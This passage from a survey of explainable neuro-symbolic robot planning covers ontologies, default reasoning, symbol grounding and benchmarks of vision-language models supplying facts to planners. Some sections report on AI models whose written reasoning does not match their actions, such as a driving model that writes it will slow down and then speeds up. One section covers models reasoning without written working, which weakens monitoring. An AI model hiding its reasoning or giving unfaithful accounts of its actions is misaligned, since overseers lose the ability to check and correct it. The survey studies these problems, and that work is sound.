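KnowRob is an older and widely known framework of this type. Tenorth and Beetz introduced it in 2009 for personal robots, and a second generation followed in 2018. It loads OWL ontologies into a knowledge base that programs can query in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. According to Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, it also serves as an episodic memory that can record when each fact held. For example, (blue-mug, inside, dishwasher) might hold from 9:00 to 10:30. People write the ontologies and rules, and the robot can add records of its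 own experience. KnowRob is general infrastructure, so the relevant measurements come from the applications that researchers build on it.

### Using an ontology to compare two plans

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used KnowRob to explain why a robot might prefer one plan to another. In their example, someone asks a robot to bring a drink. The planner finds a six-step plan for tea that takes 27 seconds and an eight-step plan for cola that takes 59 seconds. The system stores both plans as facts, along with each plan's cost, expected duration and number of steps.

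Simple rules then compare the plans, rating one as better only if it scores lower on all three measures. If one plan has a lower cost but takes longer, neither is rated better. A program collects the facts that differ between the plans and turns them into sentences. The text begins "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'", and further sentences give the costs and the steps that differ. Users can choose among three levels of detail, which correspond to how many links the program follows from the two plans.

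The researchers tested this on 30 pairs of plans from three planning competition domains. The baseline was their earlier program, which described each plan separately and left the listener to find the differences. They calculated how long each text would take to hear at 160 words a minute.

| Level of detail | Baseline, average seconds | Contrastive text, average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
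| 2 | 171 | 101 |
| 3 | 783 | 259 |

At the lowest level, the new text was longer because it included the comparison, which the baseline left out. At the highest level, it used 91 facts on average where the baseline used 306, but it still took more than four minutes to hear. The researchers considered this too long for normal conversation and suggested that a robot should start with the short version. Most of the text scored at about college level on a standard readability formula. The researchers ran no study with users, so the results don't show whether people understood the shorter explanations better.

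The comparison also depends on what the rules measure. In the example, tea is "better" because it is cheaper, quicker and takes fewer steps, regardless of whether the person wants tea. An engineer could add a measure for preference, but without one the text accurately reports a comparison that may miss what matters most to the listener. The researchers suggest a robot could also use the explanation to ask the person to choose.

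### Defaults and exceptions

"Cups are usually in cupboards" is a default, a rule that holds unless there is evidence against it. Ordinary logic has no such rules. Once a conclusion follows from a set of facts, it still follows after someone adds more facts. A default conclusion may have to go when a new fact arrives, and logics that allow this are called non-monotonic. Default logic, one of them, writes the rule about mugs like this:

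mug(x) : in(x, cupboard) / in(x, cupboard)

The system concludes that a mug is in the cupboard unless something it holds true contradicts this. If the robot then sees the mug in the dishwasher, the conclusion no longer follows.

OntoPlan withdraws inferences because facts change, not because its rules allow exceptions. When the robot carries the toothbrush out of a room, the system removes an old fact and everything inferred from it. OWL in general doesn't allow exceptions either. If an ontology states that every mug is in a cupboard, that a mug can be in only one place, and that this mug is in the dishwasher, the result is a contradiction. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues mention non-monotonic logic as a possible complement to ontologies, and point to work by Sridharan that combines it with deep learning.

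Defaults can also conflict. A designer might add a rule that mugs in this kitchen hang on hooks, although the rule for cups places them in the cupboard. By a common convention, the more specific rule applies. Quillian's outward search suggests one simple way to find it, because a program that starts at the blue mug reaches a link about mugs in this kitchen before a link about cups in general. The convention does not resolve conflicts in which neither category is more specific. For example, if someone uses a mug as a pencil holder, the rule for cups places it in the cupboard and the rule for pencil holders places it on the desk.

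### When the rule is false in this kitchen

A new robot that has only the general link from cups to cupboards may enter a household that hangs its mugs on hooks by the sink. Its behavior there depends on how its designers implemented the link. *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a robot associates mugs with kitchens but also allows for a mug in the living room.

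If an ontology has a strict rule that every mug is in the cupboard, the system adds in(blue-mug, cupboard) to the symbolic state. The planner then returns a valid plan to open the cupboard and take the mug, but the plan fails because the cupboard contains no mug. Deleting the false fact does not help, because the rule derives it again as long as the blue mug is classified as a mug. The robot could replan and go back to the same cupboard.

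If the rule that mugs are in the cupboard is a default, a mistake wastes one look. The robot opens the cupboard, records that the mug is not there, and drops the conclusion that it is. This works only if the robot can record a negative fact, which takes more than its camera failing to detect a mug, since the mug might be behind a stack of plates. After dropping the conclusion, the robot has no location for the mug, so it has to try another likely place, search the room or ask someone.

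The robot also has to decide what to remember. One missing mug may only mean that someone is drinking from it, in which case the general link is still right for this kitchen. After ten visits with no mugs in the cupboard, a separate link for this household makes sense. The links do not determine how many visits are enough, so the designers could set a threshold, estimate a probability from the robot's records, or let the residents correct the link.

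OntoPlan had a similar problem in a test with ten deliberately ambiguous instructions. One asked it to return some shoes to their original place. The system asked which of two closets to use, a sensible guess, but in this house the shoes belonged on a bookshelf. It put them there after the person answered. The system reached the goal in eight of the ten tasks with real answers, but in only one when Nam and colleagues replaced them with a fixed reply to make reasonable assumptions. Ten tasks is a small sample, and the guess about closets probably came from the language model, since the ontology's rules cover locations but not where shoes belong. Still, the scene data included both the shoes and the bookshelf, and the missing information was that this household kept the shoes there.

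The choice between a strict rule and a default also affects the robot's explanation. If someone asks why it opened an empty cupboard, a robot that stored the default's conclusion as an ordinary fact can only answer, falsely, that the mug was in the cupboard. If it also stored where the conclusion came from, it can answer that cups are usually in cupboards and that it had no evidence about this mug. The resident can then correct the link by telling the robot about the hooks.

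## What it takes for a robot's reasoning to be inspectable

A robot might open an empty cupboard and, when asked why, answer that the mug was inside. That answer is false, but it may still describe the robot's reasoning exactly, because its planner treated in(blue-mug, cupboard) as a fact. People who call such robots explainable often fail to distinguish accuracy about the world from accuracy about the robot's reasoning.

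### An accurate account of a mistake

In the cup errand, suppose the cupboard door is shut but the neural network classifies it as open. The symbolic state then contains open(cupboard), in(cup, cupboard) and hand-empty. The planner therefore leaves out open-door and returns a two-step plan to take the cup and place it on the table. The plan is valid under the action model, but the gripper hits the door. When someone asks why the robot did not open the cupboard first, it answers that the cupboard was already open.

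This answer is faithful as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the term in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, because it accurately represents the reasoning that led to the system's output. The planner left out open-door because of the fact open(cupboard), and the answer cites that fact. The answer is still incorrect, because the door was shut. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness without looking at the right answers, since an explanation method should work on a system's mistakes as well as its successes.

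An explanation can also be correct without being faithful. A robot might be designed to pull every handle it sees, while a separate language model writes its explanations. The explanation "I opened the cupboard because the cup was inside" could be right about where the cup was, but the robot would have pulled the handle anyway. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes describing how a model made a decision from giving a sound argument for that decision.

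Most people would probably accept the handle-puller's explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and they regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who relies on software's explanation of its prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An owner who believed the handle-puller's explanation would expect it to leave the medicine cabinet alone when fetching cups.

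Inspectability is a property of the whole system, unlike faithfulness and correctness, which are properties of particular explanations. A system is inspectable if a person can read its intermediate facts and steps and check them. The cup robot can be inspectable even when it is wrong. An engineer who finds open(cupboard) in its log can look at the camera image from the same moment, see a closed door, and conclude that the network, not the planner, made the mistake. This works only if the robot saves the image and the facts along with the plan.

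### Interpretable by design

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) notes that researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently, but Rudin makes a useful distinction. Some systems, such as symbolic planners, are interpretable by design because their restricted form lets people follow their inner workings. Others are black boxes that researchers explain after the fact by building a second model.

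Jacovi and Goldberg warn that interpretability by design is a claim that needs testing. Many researchers once treated a language network's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each word, as a built-in explanation. Later experiments cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the network's reasoning.

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes a test that suits robots. People should be able to understand a system's intermediate states without extra tools, and changing one of those states should change what the system does next. An engineer can try this on the cup robot by deleting open(cupboard) and running the planner again. The new plan begins with open-door because the planner receives no camera image and the deleted fact was its only information about the door.

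Timing also matters because, as Yang argues, tools applied after a system has finished cannot stop a harmful output, whereas readable intermediate states let someone intervene first. The cup robot has its facts and plan before its arm moves, so a resident looking at a screen could see the two-step plan, notice the missing step and stop the robot.

The most recent general statement on these systems comes from a working group at an October 2026 workshop. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write that neurosymbolic models can typically count as interpretable by design if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. A person can then trace which symbols led to a prediction and how, correct a wrong symbol, and possibly retrain the network so that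 it does not repeat the error. The symbolic part also has to be present when the system runs, which excludes networks trained with rules but deployed without them.

Marra and colleagues concede that explanations of this kind, though faithful to the explicit symbolic computation, "do not by themselves explain how the neural component produced its symbols". In the cup errand, a person can trace the missing step back to open(cupboard), but no further. The network might have mistaken a reflection for an opening, or a dark door for a gap, and the plan would not help to determine which. The researchers suggest studying the network separately, for instance by identifying the internal circuits responsible for a result.

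A plan-based explanation depends on the robot having collected its facts correctly, and a large share of the errors that matter occur during that collection. Most failures of the household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues happened at this stage. The explanation can still show an engineer which fact to investigate.

### The argument in four premises

The conditions set by Marra and colleagues concern models that make predictions. A robot also has to move, and it often has to answer to someone who has never seen a rule written down. The argument that a neuro-symbolic robot has explainable reasoning therefore needs more than their two conditions:

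Premise 1: The symbols are true of the scene and mean what their names say.

Premise 2: The action model is accurate and readable.

Premise 3: The plan governs what the robot does.

Premise 4: The person asking can follow the account.

Conclusion: The robot's facts, rules and plan give that person a true and understandable explanation of what it did.

Premise 1 can fail because a single fact is false, as with the cupboard door, and that error is visible in one image. It can also fail because a symbol has the wrong meaning throughout, which may show up only in an unfamiliar setting. Suppose a network learned to report "open" whenever shelves were visible. It would be right in every kitchen with solid doors, and an engineer comparing its facts with the images there would find no errors. In a kitchen with glass doors, it would report every cupboard as open.

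Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, list among the benefits of neuro-symbolic systems that people can examine the symbols and that the program explains the output faithfully. Their own tests show that the symbols can still be wrong. One system identified plants by passing a network's description of a leaf's edge, shape and texture to a decision tree, and it learned from the plant names alone. In cases where this system named the plant correctly and a similar system built on Gemini did not, people who looked at the leaves judged the trained network's description of the edge wrong 59 per cent of the time, and of the shape 60 per cent. They often disagreed with one another, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the program's faithful explanations of correct answers often rested on descriptions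 that people rejected, a problem related to what researchers call reasoning shortcuts.

If premise 2 fails because the action model is inaccurate, the robot will give faithful explanations that cite false rules. Suppose an engineer wrote by mistake that taking a cup requires the kettle to be off. The robot would switch off a kettle that someone was using and, when asked why, cite the rule. The explanation would show the engineer which line to correct. This is probably the strongest practical case for inspectability, but it depends on the action model being readable. If the robot had discovered its own symbols, as DeepSym does, the rule might connect pattern 0110 to pattern 1011. The log would be just as exact, but the engineer would have to work out what the patterns stand for before finding the mistake.

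Accuracy also depends on what the model's writers wanted. Marra and colleagues point out that a system may provably satisfy its formal specification and still not do what its user intended.

If premise 3 fails, the explanation is no longer faithful to the robot's behaviour. For example, the plan might contain take(cup, cupboard), but the learned skill that carries out this step might close the gripper on a glass beside the cup. The plan still explains why the robot reached into the cupboard, but not why it is holding a glass. Unlike the planner, the skill receives camera images, so the symbolic state doesn't fully determine what the robot does. Even a skill that picks up the right object makes many choices that are not recorded in the symbolic state. If the arm knocks over the glass on its way to the cup, the plan does not explain why it took that path.

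Premise 4 fails when the account is too long or too technical for the person who asked. The most detailed explanations that Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues generated would take more than four minutes to hear. An engineer might want all of that detail, while a resident might give up after two sentences. The explanation is still faithful and correct, so this failure is easier to repair than the others, for example with a shorter version. Testing whether people understand an explanation requires user studies.

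But such studies cannot establish the other premises. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users tell right answers from wrong ones, even though they don't reflect how the system decided.

### Reasoning written in ordinary language

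The main alternative to a symbolic plan is for a language model or VLA to write out its reasoning as text before it acts. Most people can read the text, and nobody has to define predicates or actions beforehand. The text can also mention things for which no engineer wrote a symbol, such as a child's arm in the way of the door. This approach does well on premise 4 but is weak on premise 3, because the text may have little to do with what the model then does.

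There is good reason to expect some connection between a language model's written reasoning and its computation. The model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text, so long chains of reasoning have to pass through what it writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps. Reasoning that fits within that length need not appear in the text.

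Models can now do a great deal of reasoning without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's December report on how easily people can oversee AI agents, found that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Both times are estimates. Planning to open a cupboard and take out a cup takes a person a few seconds, so a model of this strength probably does not need to write anything to arrive at the plan. If it does write reasons, a reader cannot tell from the text whether they record how it reached the plan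 or were added afterwards.

Researchers can interfere with a robot's written reasoning to test whether it affects the robot's movements. In *Fast ECoT* (2025), researchers cut a robot model's reasoning short at various points, forced it to act, and measured how far its movement differed from the one it made after reasoning in full. The movement changed little even with no reasoning at all, probably because they had built the model from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without writing anything.

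Written reasoning can also improve a robot's performance without being faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied this in models that plan a car's path. They checked five links: whether the scene description fits the camera image, whether the justification fits the description, whether the driving decision fits the justification, and whether the path fits both the decision and the justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the links, and it had mostly agreed with human annotators in earlier tests.

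On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links held in 27.7 per cent of the starting model's answers. Further training that rewarded accurate driving paths raised this to 43.4 per cent. Training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 61.4 per cent, but path errors were about 4 per cent larger than with training for accuracy alone. When the researchers added a cyclist to the image in one test, the model trained for accuracy wrote that it should slow down, then planned a path on which the car sped up.

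Consistency between a model's stated reasoning and its path is only a minimum requirement, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could write a description, justification and decision that all fit its path, yet compute the path directly from the camera image. A classical planner cannot compute its plan this way, because it has no access to the image.

A robot can also write a correct plan and then fail to follow it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a VLA that writes a plan for a robot arm and then moves it. On familiar tasks its written plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. In one illustration, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the arm took the cream cheese. The researchers had the model propose several movements, simulated the result of each, and used a VLM to choose the one that best matched the plan. This improved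 success on familiar tasks by 8 per cent, but it requires a good simulation of what each movement will do.

A symbolic plan carried out by learned skills can go wrong in the same way, so this problem favours neither approach. The symbolic planner's advantage is in the earlier step from facts to plan. A language model whose plans pass a validator has part of that advantage, but the causal links do not show why the model produced that plan rather than another valid one.

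### Rules extracted from a trained network

Another competing approach leaves the network unchanged and tries to describe it with rules. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain how the NeSyFOLD method does this for networks that classify images. The software runs all the training images through the network and records, as a one or a zero, whether each filter (a small pattern detector) responds strongly to each image. A rule-learning program then finds rules that predict the network's classification from these values.

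The initial rules refer to filters by number. For example, one rule classifies an image as a kitchen if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not. To make the rules readable, the software finds the images that activate each filter most strongly, compares the active regions with objects that people have outlined, and names the filter after the object with the best overlap. A rule might then classify a room as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. Long lists of rules soon become unreadable, so researchers may train the network to rely on fewer filters, which often shortens the rules by more than 60 per cent.

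Rules obtained this way approximate the network's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term fidelity for how often an explanatory model reaches the same decision as the original. The rules extracted in *Bern2Edge* (2026) had a fidelity of 91.8 per cent on a set of telescope data. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), the networks were right 95.1 to 96.3 per cent of the time and their extracted rules 92.6 to 94 per cent, but similar accuracy does not show that the rules and the networks make the same mistakes.

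Suppose engineers extracted rules from a VLA that fetches cups, and the rules matched its choices in 92 per cent of episodes. The mismatches could still fall where an explanation matters most, because people mostly ask for one when a robot does something odd, and simple rules are likely to stop matching then. The rules are also hard to check. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of rules, deciding whether a set is free of contradictions is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

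There are two ways to close the gap. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes a type of network that, under certain conditions, corresponds exactly to a logical formula. Engineers can also replace the network's final stage with the extracted rules, as NeSyFOLD allows. The rules are then faithful because the system uses them to make its decisions, though accuracy usually drops. The system is then another neuro-symbolic hybrid, so premise 1 fully applies to it. For example, a filter named "cupboard door" because it overlapped with outlined doors might actually respond to handles, and a rule that mentions it would be misleading in a kitchen where the cupboards have no handles.

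## Turning camera images into symbolic facts

The robot that hit a shut cupboard door had planned correctly from a false fact. Premise 1 requires a robot's facts to be true of the scene and their names to match their meanings. How often the facts are true depends largely on how the robot obtains them.

### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a program's symbols could mean anything to the program itself, and not only to the people who read them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to other entries, so a reader who knows no Chinese never learns what the characters stand for. Quillian's definition of a concept as all the nodes that a search can reach has the same problem.

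Harnad proposed tying a small set of basic symbols to categories that a system can recognise with its senses. He suggested that a neural network could learn these categories. It would learn, for example, which features of its input distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" would name that category. Other symbols could get their meaning from combinations of the basic ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify the first zebra they see.

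A network that outputs open(cupboard) from a camera image does roughly what Harnad proposed. Philosophers can still dispute whether the robot understands "open", but the argument about explanation only requires the network to output open(cupboard) when the cupboard is open, and not otherwise.

### Scores, questions and lists

One method is to train a detector for each predicate. For example, people label many images of open and closed cupboards, and the detector learns to output a score between 0 and 1. The planner needs a true or false value, so an engineer sets a threshold.

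Suppose the score *p* is well calibrated, meaning that cupboards with a score of 0.8 are open eight times out of ten. If the software records the cupboard as open, the robot hits a closed door with probability 1 − *p*. If the software records it as closed, the robot wastes time trying to open an open door with probability *p*. Recording "open" is the better choice when

(1 − p) × cost of a collision < p × cost of a wasted attempt

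If a collision is nine times as bad as a wasted attempt, the threshold should be 0.9. That suits a robot reaching for a cup, but not one that has to shut every cupboard before a toddler visits, because the robot would record an open cupboard that scores 0.85 as closed and leave it open. The best threshold depends on how the planner will use the fact, but an engineer usually has to set it before anyone gives the robot a goal.

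A VLM removes the need for labelled examples of each predicate. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) uses a template to turn each possible fact into a yes/no question, so that holding(bowl) becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?" This is simple, but the number of questions grows quickly with the number of objects. With *n* blocks on a table there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible facts of the form on(x, y), or 30 for six blocks and 380 for twenty. *ViPlan* also found that some VLMs answered yes far too often and others nearly always answered no.

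A VLM can instead write out all the true facts at once. In *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026), the model first lists the objects in view and their types. Software then restricts each predicate to objects of the right type. In the kitchen domain, the model could not write in(cupboard, cup), because a cup is not a container. It could still wrongly write in(cup, cupboard) when the cup is on the draining board. It could also leave out a true fact, which a PDDL planner would then treat as false.

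Azirar and colleagues scored these lists with F1, which is 1 for a perfect list and falls when a list contains false facts or omits true ones. On photographs of real blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both scored 1.00. ViLaIn, an older system that passes the image through an object detector, a captioning model and a language model in turn, scored at most 0.32 on the same photographs. In a simulated kitchen with small objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.85 and Flash Lite 0.70. Gemini 3.1 Pro found every object in that kitchen, so its errors were in the relations between them.

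### Checking the facts while the robot acts

Facts go out of date as the robot moves things, and actions can fail, so Merler and colleagues keep querying the VLM during execution. In the cup errand, their software would ask the VLM before take(cup, cupboard) whether the cup is in the cupboard, whether the cupboard is open and whether the robot is holding anything. After the action, it would ask whether the robot is holding the cup. If an answer differed from the action model's prediction, the software would ask about every possible fact again, and the planner would make a new plan.

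These checks can detect dropped objects. In a preliminary version of their block-stacking test, Merler and colleagues made actions fail at random one time in ten, and success rates stayed about the same.

The checks are less good at catching perception mistakes because the same VLM answers the questions. In one household task, the robot had to make sure that two windows were open. One already was, but the VLM answered that it was closed, so the planner chose to open it and the simulator rejected the action. The VLM's written reasoning, that the panes were aligned with the frame and there was no visible gap, would probably convince anyone who couldn't see the window. The rejected action changed nothing, so the next image was the same. Because the researchers had set the models to give the same output for the same input, the robot could repeat the attempt indefinitely.

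The opposite mistake, marking a true fact as false, can end the task. In a block-stacking example, the VLM wrongly classified an orange block as not being at the top of its column. The planner then had no legal way to move the block and found no plan.

Merler and colleagues reminded the VLM of its earlier answers and of the failed action, but this barely changed the success rate. Asking it to write out its reasoning before each answer did not consistently help either.

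### Keeping uncertainty inside the planner

Engineers can avoid thresholds by letting the planner work with the scores themselves. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* shows how this works for stacking blocks. For each block *x* and each possible support *y*, the network gives a value F(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1 for how strongly the image suggests that *x* rests on *y*. The values for each block add up to 1. The rule that a block is clear when nothing rests on it becomes a product over all the other blocks *z*:

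clear(x) = ∏ (1 − F(z, x))

Suppose block c is on the table and the network gives a value of 0.7 for b resting on c. If no other block could be on c, clear(c) is 0.3. If the planner puts its full weight on moving c onto a clear block d, only 0.3 of the move takes effect. In the next state, c is 0.3 on d and 0.7 on the table. The program measures how far the final state is from the goal and gradually adjusts the weights on the actions to reduce that distance. In this example, it would learn to put weight on moving b first, because that raises clear(c).

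The same adjustment can extend to the vision network's parameters. In a test on 100 block-stacking tasks with blurred images, the system found valid plans for 59 when the vision network was fixed and 83 when planning could adjust it. On clear images, it solved 596 of 600 tasks with or without the adjustment. It also solved 596 when given the true facts, so vision errors did not cause the remaining failures.

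Soft values make the system harder to interpret. An engineer can still follow it much better than a VLA, because the facts keep their names and the final plan is an ordinary list of actions. But a state in which the fact "c is on d" has a value of 0.3 doesn't match any arrangement of blocks, and a resident won't learn much from it about where the block is.

A more serious problem is that the system can change the facts while it plans. The adjustments favour readings of the image from which the goal is easy to reach, whether or not the blocks are arranged that way. If someone asked why the system treated c as clear, part of the true answer might be that the goal required moving c. The researchers included a penalty that keeps the new values close to the original ones. They also ran each plan from the true starting state, so plans built on badly wrong revisions would mostly have failed. They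 reported how many plans were valid, but not whether the revised facts were more accurate.

Ordinary true-or-false facts can also be skewed toward what a planner can solve. ViLaIn passes a planner's error messages back to the language model, which then corrects its problem file. Azirar and colleagues point out that the model does this without checking the scene again, so its corrections may favor a problem that the planner can solve over an accurate one. In their rerun of ViLaIn on real blocks, two rounds of correction lowered the F1 score of its goals from 1.00 to 0.80.

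### ViPlan: supplying facts or planning directly

Merler and colleagues built ViPlan to compare two uses of the same VLMs. In one, the VLM answers yes/no questions and a conventional planner, Fast Downward, chooses the actions. In the other, the VLM receives the image, the goal and a description of the available actions, and chooses the next action or writes a whole plan. It plans again after every action and is told which of its earlier actions failed.

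The tasks come from two settings, each with 75 tasks in three levels of difficulty. The Blocksworld tasks use realistic images of coloured blocks in columns, with every block visible. In the household tasks, a simulated robot must do jobs such as sorting books, putting away groceries or closing up a house, and its camera shows only part of the scene. The researchers screened 21 openly available VLMs and ran the full comparison on the best five, which had between 27 and 78 billion parameters.

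| Average success, per cent | Blocks, simple | Blocks, medium | Blocks, hard | Household, simple | Household, medium | Household, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM supplies facts to a planner | 67 | 47 | 24 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| VLM plans directly | 22 | 6 | 1 | 58 | 27 | 18 |

Overall, supplying facts to a planner did better in Blocksworld (46 per cent to 9) but worse in the household (5 per cent to 34). GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers ran for reference, showed the same pattern.

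The household result is surprising because both approaches had a lot of help. The simulator supplied correct information about everything outside the camera's view, as text for the direct planner and as entries in the symbolic state for the conventional planner. When a room contained several identical objects, the researchers drew labelled boxes around them. The VLM only had to answer questions about what it could see, but its wrong answers still caused about 19 in 20 tasks to fail.

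The models' accuracy on individual predicates largely explains this. In Blocksworld, the stronger models were nearly perfect on whether one block was on another and which column was further left. In the household, even the best models were below 90 per cent on whether a container was open, whether an object was next to another, and whether the robot could reach it. They did better on whether the robot was holding something and whether one object was inside another. Without written reasoning, the five main models answered between 46 and 80 per cent of all household questions correctly. "Is the cupboard open?" therefore belongs to one of the harder groups, although it looks like the easiest question in the cup errand.

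The researchers also tested one model, InternVL3.5 38B, with every image replaced by a blank one and the text unchanged. When the model supplied facts to a planner, its success rate fell to zero in both settings, from 83 per cent in Blocksworld and 4 per cent in the household. When it planned directly, its success rate fell from 16 to 4 per cent in Blocksworld, stayed at 24 per cent in the household, and rose from 44 to 64 per cent on the simple household tasks.

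A model that does as well without images as with them is not using the camera much. The goal, the simulator's text and general knowledge of how people put away groceries were apparently enough. The test used one model and 25 tasks at each level, so the rise in success on simple tasks when images were removed could be chance. Success on hard household tasks also fell from 20 per cent to zero. Still, the direct planner's lead on household tasks is weak evidence that it interprets images better.

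### How small errors add up

One ViPlan task can require up to 120 correct answers. If each answer is right with probability *a*, and the errors are independent, all *n* answers are right with probability *a*ⁿ. For 120 answers at 99 per cent accuracy, that is

0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30

A VLM that makes one mistake in a hundred would therefore have less than a one-in-three chance of completing such a task without a mistake.

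| Accuracy per answer | All of 6 right | All of 20 right | All of 120 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 12% | 0.0003% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 89% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all 120 answers right, a model would need to be about 99.91 per cent accurate on each one. No model in ViPlan came near that accuracy in the household tasks.

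The calculation simplifies by treating mistakes as independent and always harmful. Mistakes are probably not independent, because a VLM that misreads a dark corner of an image will get several related questions wrong. The same number of mistakes then falls in fewer tasks, so more tasks have none. Many mistakes are also harmless. In ViPlan, the VLM answers questions about which columns are to the left and right of each other, but the only Blocksworld action doesn't depend on the answers, so a mistake there need not affect the plan.

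A robot's overall perception accuracy gives little idea of how often its plans will work, because some mistakes matter more than others. On the hard Blocksworld tasks, InternVL3.5 38B and InternVL3.5 8B both answered 98 per cent of questions correctly, but the larger model solved 60 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one solved 8 per cent. The likely reason is the predicate *clear*, which means that a block is at the top of its column. The robot can move only clear blocks, so every move depends on this predicate. The larger model answered essentially all of the questions about it correctly, and the smaller one answered 81 per cent correctly.

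The system can also avoid asking whether a block is clear. A block is clear if no other block is on it, so a program can work this out from the answers about whether one block is on another. Both models got at least 95 per cent of those answers right. Planners can compute derived predicates like this, as they do with rules from an ontology.

### Facts outside the camera's view

Robots in homes rarely see everything they need to know, which researchers call partial observability. In the full mathematical treatment, the robot keeps a probability for every possible state of the world, for example 0.7 that the cup is in the left cupboard, 0.2 in the right one and 0.1 in the dishwasher, and updates these numbers after each look. The amount of computation becomes very large as the number of objects grows. Azirar and colleagues define their problem this way, but they use true or false values in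 their experiments and leave the probabilities for future work.

ViPlan avoids the problem by having the simulator supply the facts the camera misses. Merler and colleagues chose this design because the robot would otherwise have to explore a lot. A real robot has no simulator, so it has to look for those facts itself.

The household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues searches its surroundings only for facts relevant to its goal. If the goal is to put a wineglass in the dishwasher, the agent looks for those two objects, opening containers and moving between rooms as necessary. In the researchers' example, it passes a symbolic state of six facts to the planning stage: the kitchen, the table and the dishwasher are visible, the wineglass is on the table, the dishwasher is closed, and the robot's hand is empty. If each fact were independently 99 per cent reliable, all six would be right about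 94 per cent of the time.

If the VLM outputs that the wineglass is on the table, the program records this only after further views or a successful interaction, such as briefly picking up the glass and putting it back. The VLM's general knowledge affects where the agent looks, but not what the program records.

Albinhassan and colleagues tested the agent on 200 tasks in the VirtualHome simulator and 134 in the ALFWorld simulator, using three sizes of the VLM Qwen3.5. They report success rates above 90 per cent in both. To test the planning stage separately, they used the largest model and compared four planning methods given the same facts.

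| Planning method, starting from the same facts | VirtualHome, per cent | ALFWorld, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| Software blocks inapplicable actions | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| Tree search | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| Blocking and tree search together | 99.0 | 95.5 |

The full system completed 95.5 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, so the facts must have been good enough for at least that many. Given the same facts, the language model alone completed 15.4 per cent. Accurate facts were therefore far from sufficient in ALFWorld, where successful plans averaged eight actions and the longest had 30. The researchers did not test the system with parts of the fact-gathering stage removed, so the results don't show how much the extra viewpoints or the trial pick-ups contribute.

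Across the three model sizes, the agent failed to collect a usable state in about 2.3 per cent of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. Only about 1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks failed after it had collected one. Some failures came from small or low-contrast objects, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop. In others, the agent searched sensible places but ran out of steps before finding the object. In those searches, it recorded nothing false and could truthfully tell a resident where it had looked.

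### Why the success rates differ

A VLM that supplied facts to a planner completed 5 per cent of household tasks in ViPlan, but more than 90 per cent in the tests by Albinhassan and colleagues. Several differences could explain the gap.

ViPlan's software asks a VLM about every possible fact in view, whereas the agent of Albinhassan and colleagues collects only the facts the goal requires. Given the arithmetic above, collecting fewer facts should leave far fewer chances for error. Each ViPlan question also relies on a single image, so if the VLM cannot tell from that angle whether a drawer is open, it has no other view to check.

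The two systems also differ in how often they check the scene. ViPlan's software checks before and after every action, and each check can give a wrong answer. The agent of Albinhassan and colleagues carries out its whole plan without looking again, which works in simulators where actions reliably do what the action model predicts. If the robot dropped the wineglass on the way to the dishwasher, it would carry on with an empty hand. A robot in a real kitchen would need to do some checking, which would probably introduce some of ViPlan's errors.

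The models and tasks differ as well. Qwen3.5 is newer than any of ViPlan's five main models. Albinhassan and colleagues took the symbolic goals from the benchmarks' annotations, so their agent did not have to interpret an instruction. But it had to find the objects without help from the simulator, which should have made its task harder. Neither team ran its system on the other's tasks, so the two success rates cannot show which method is better.

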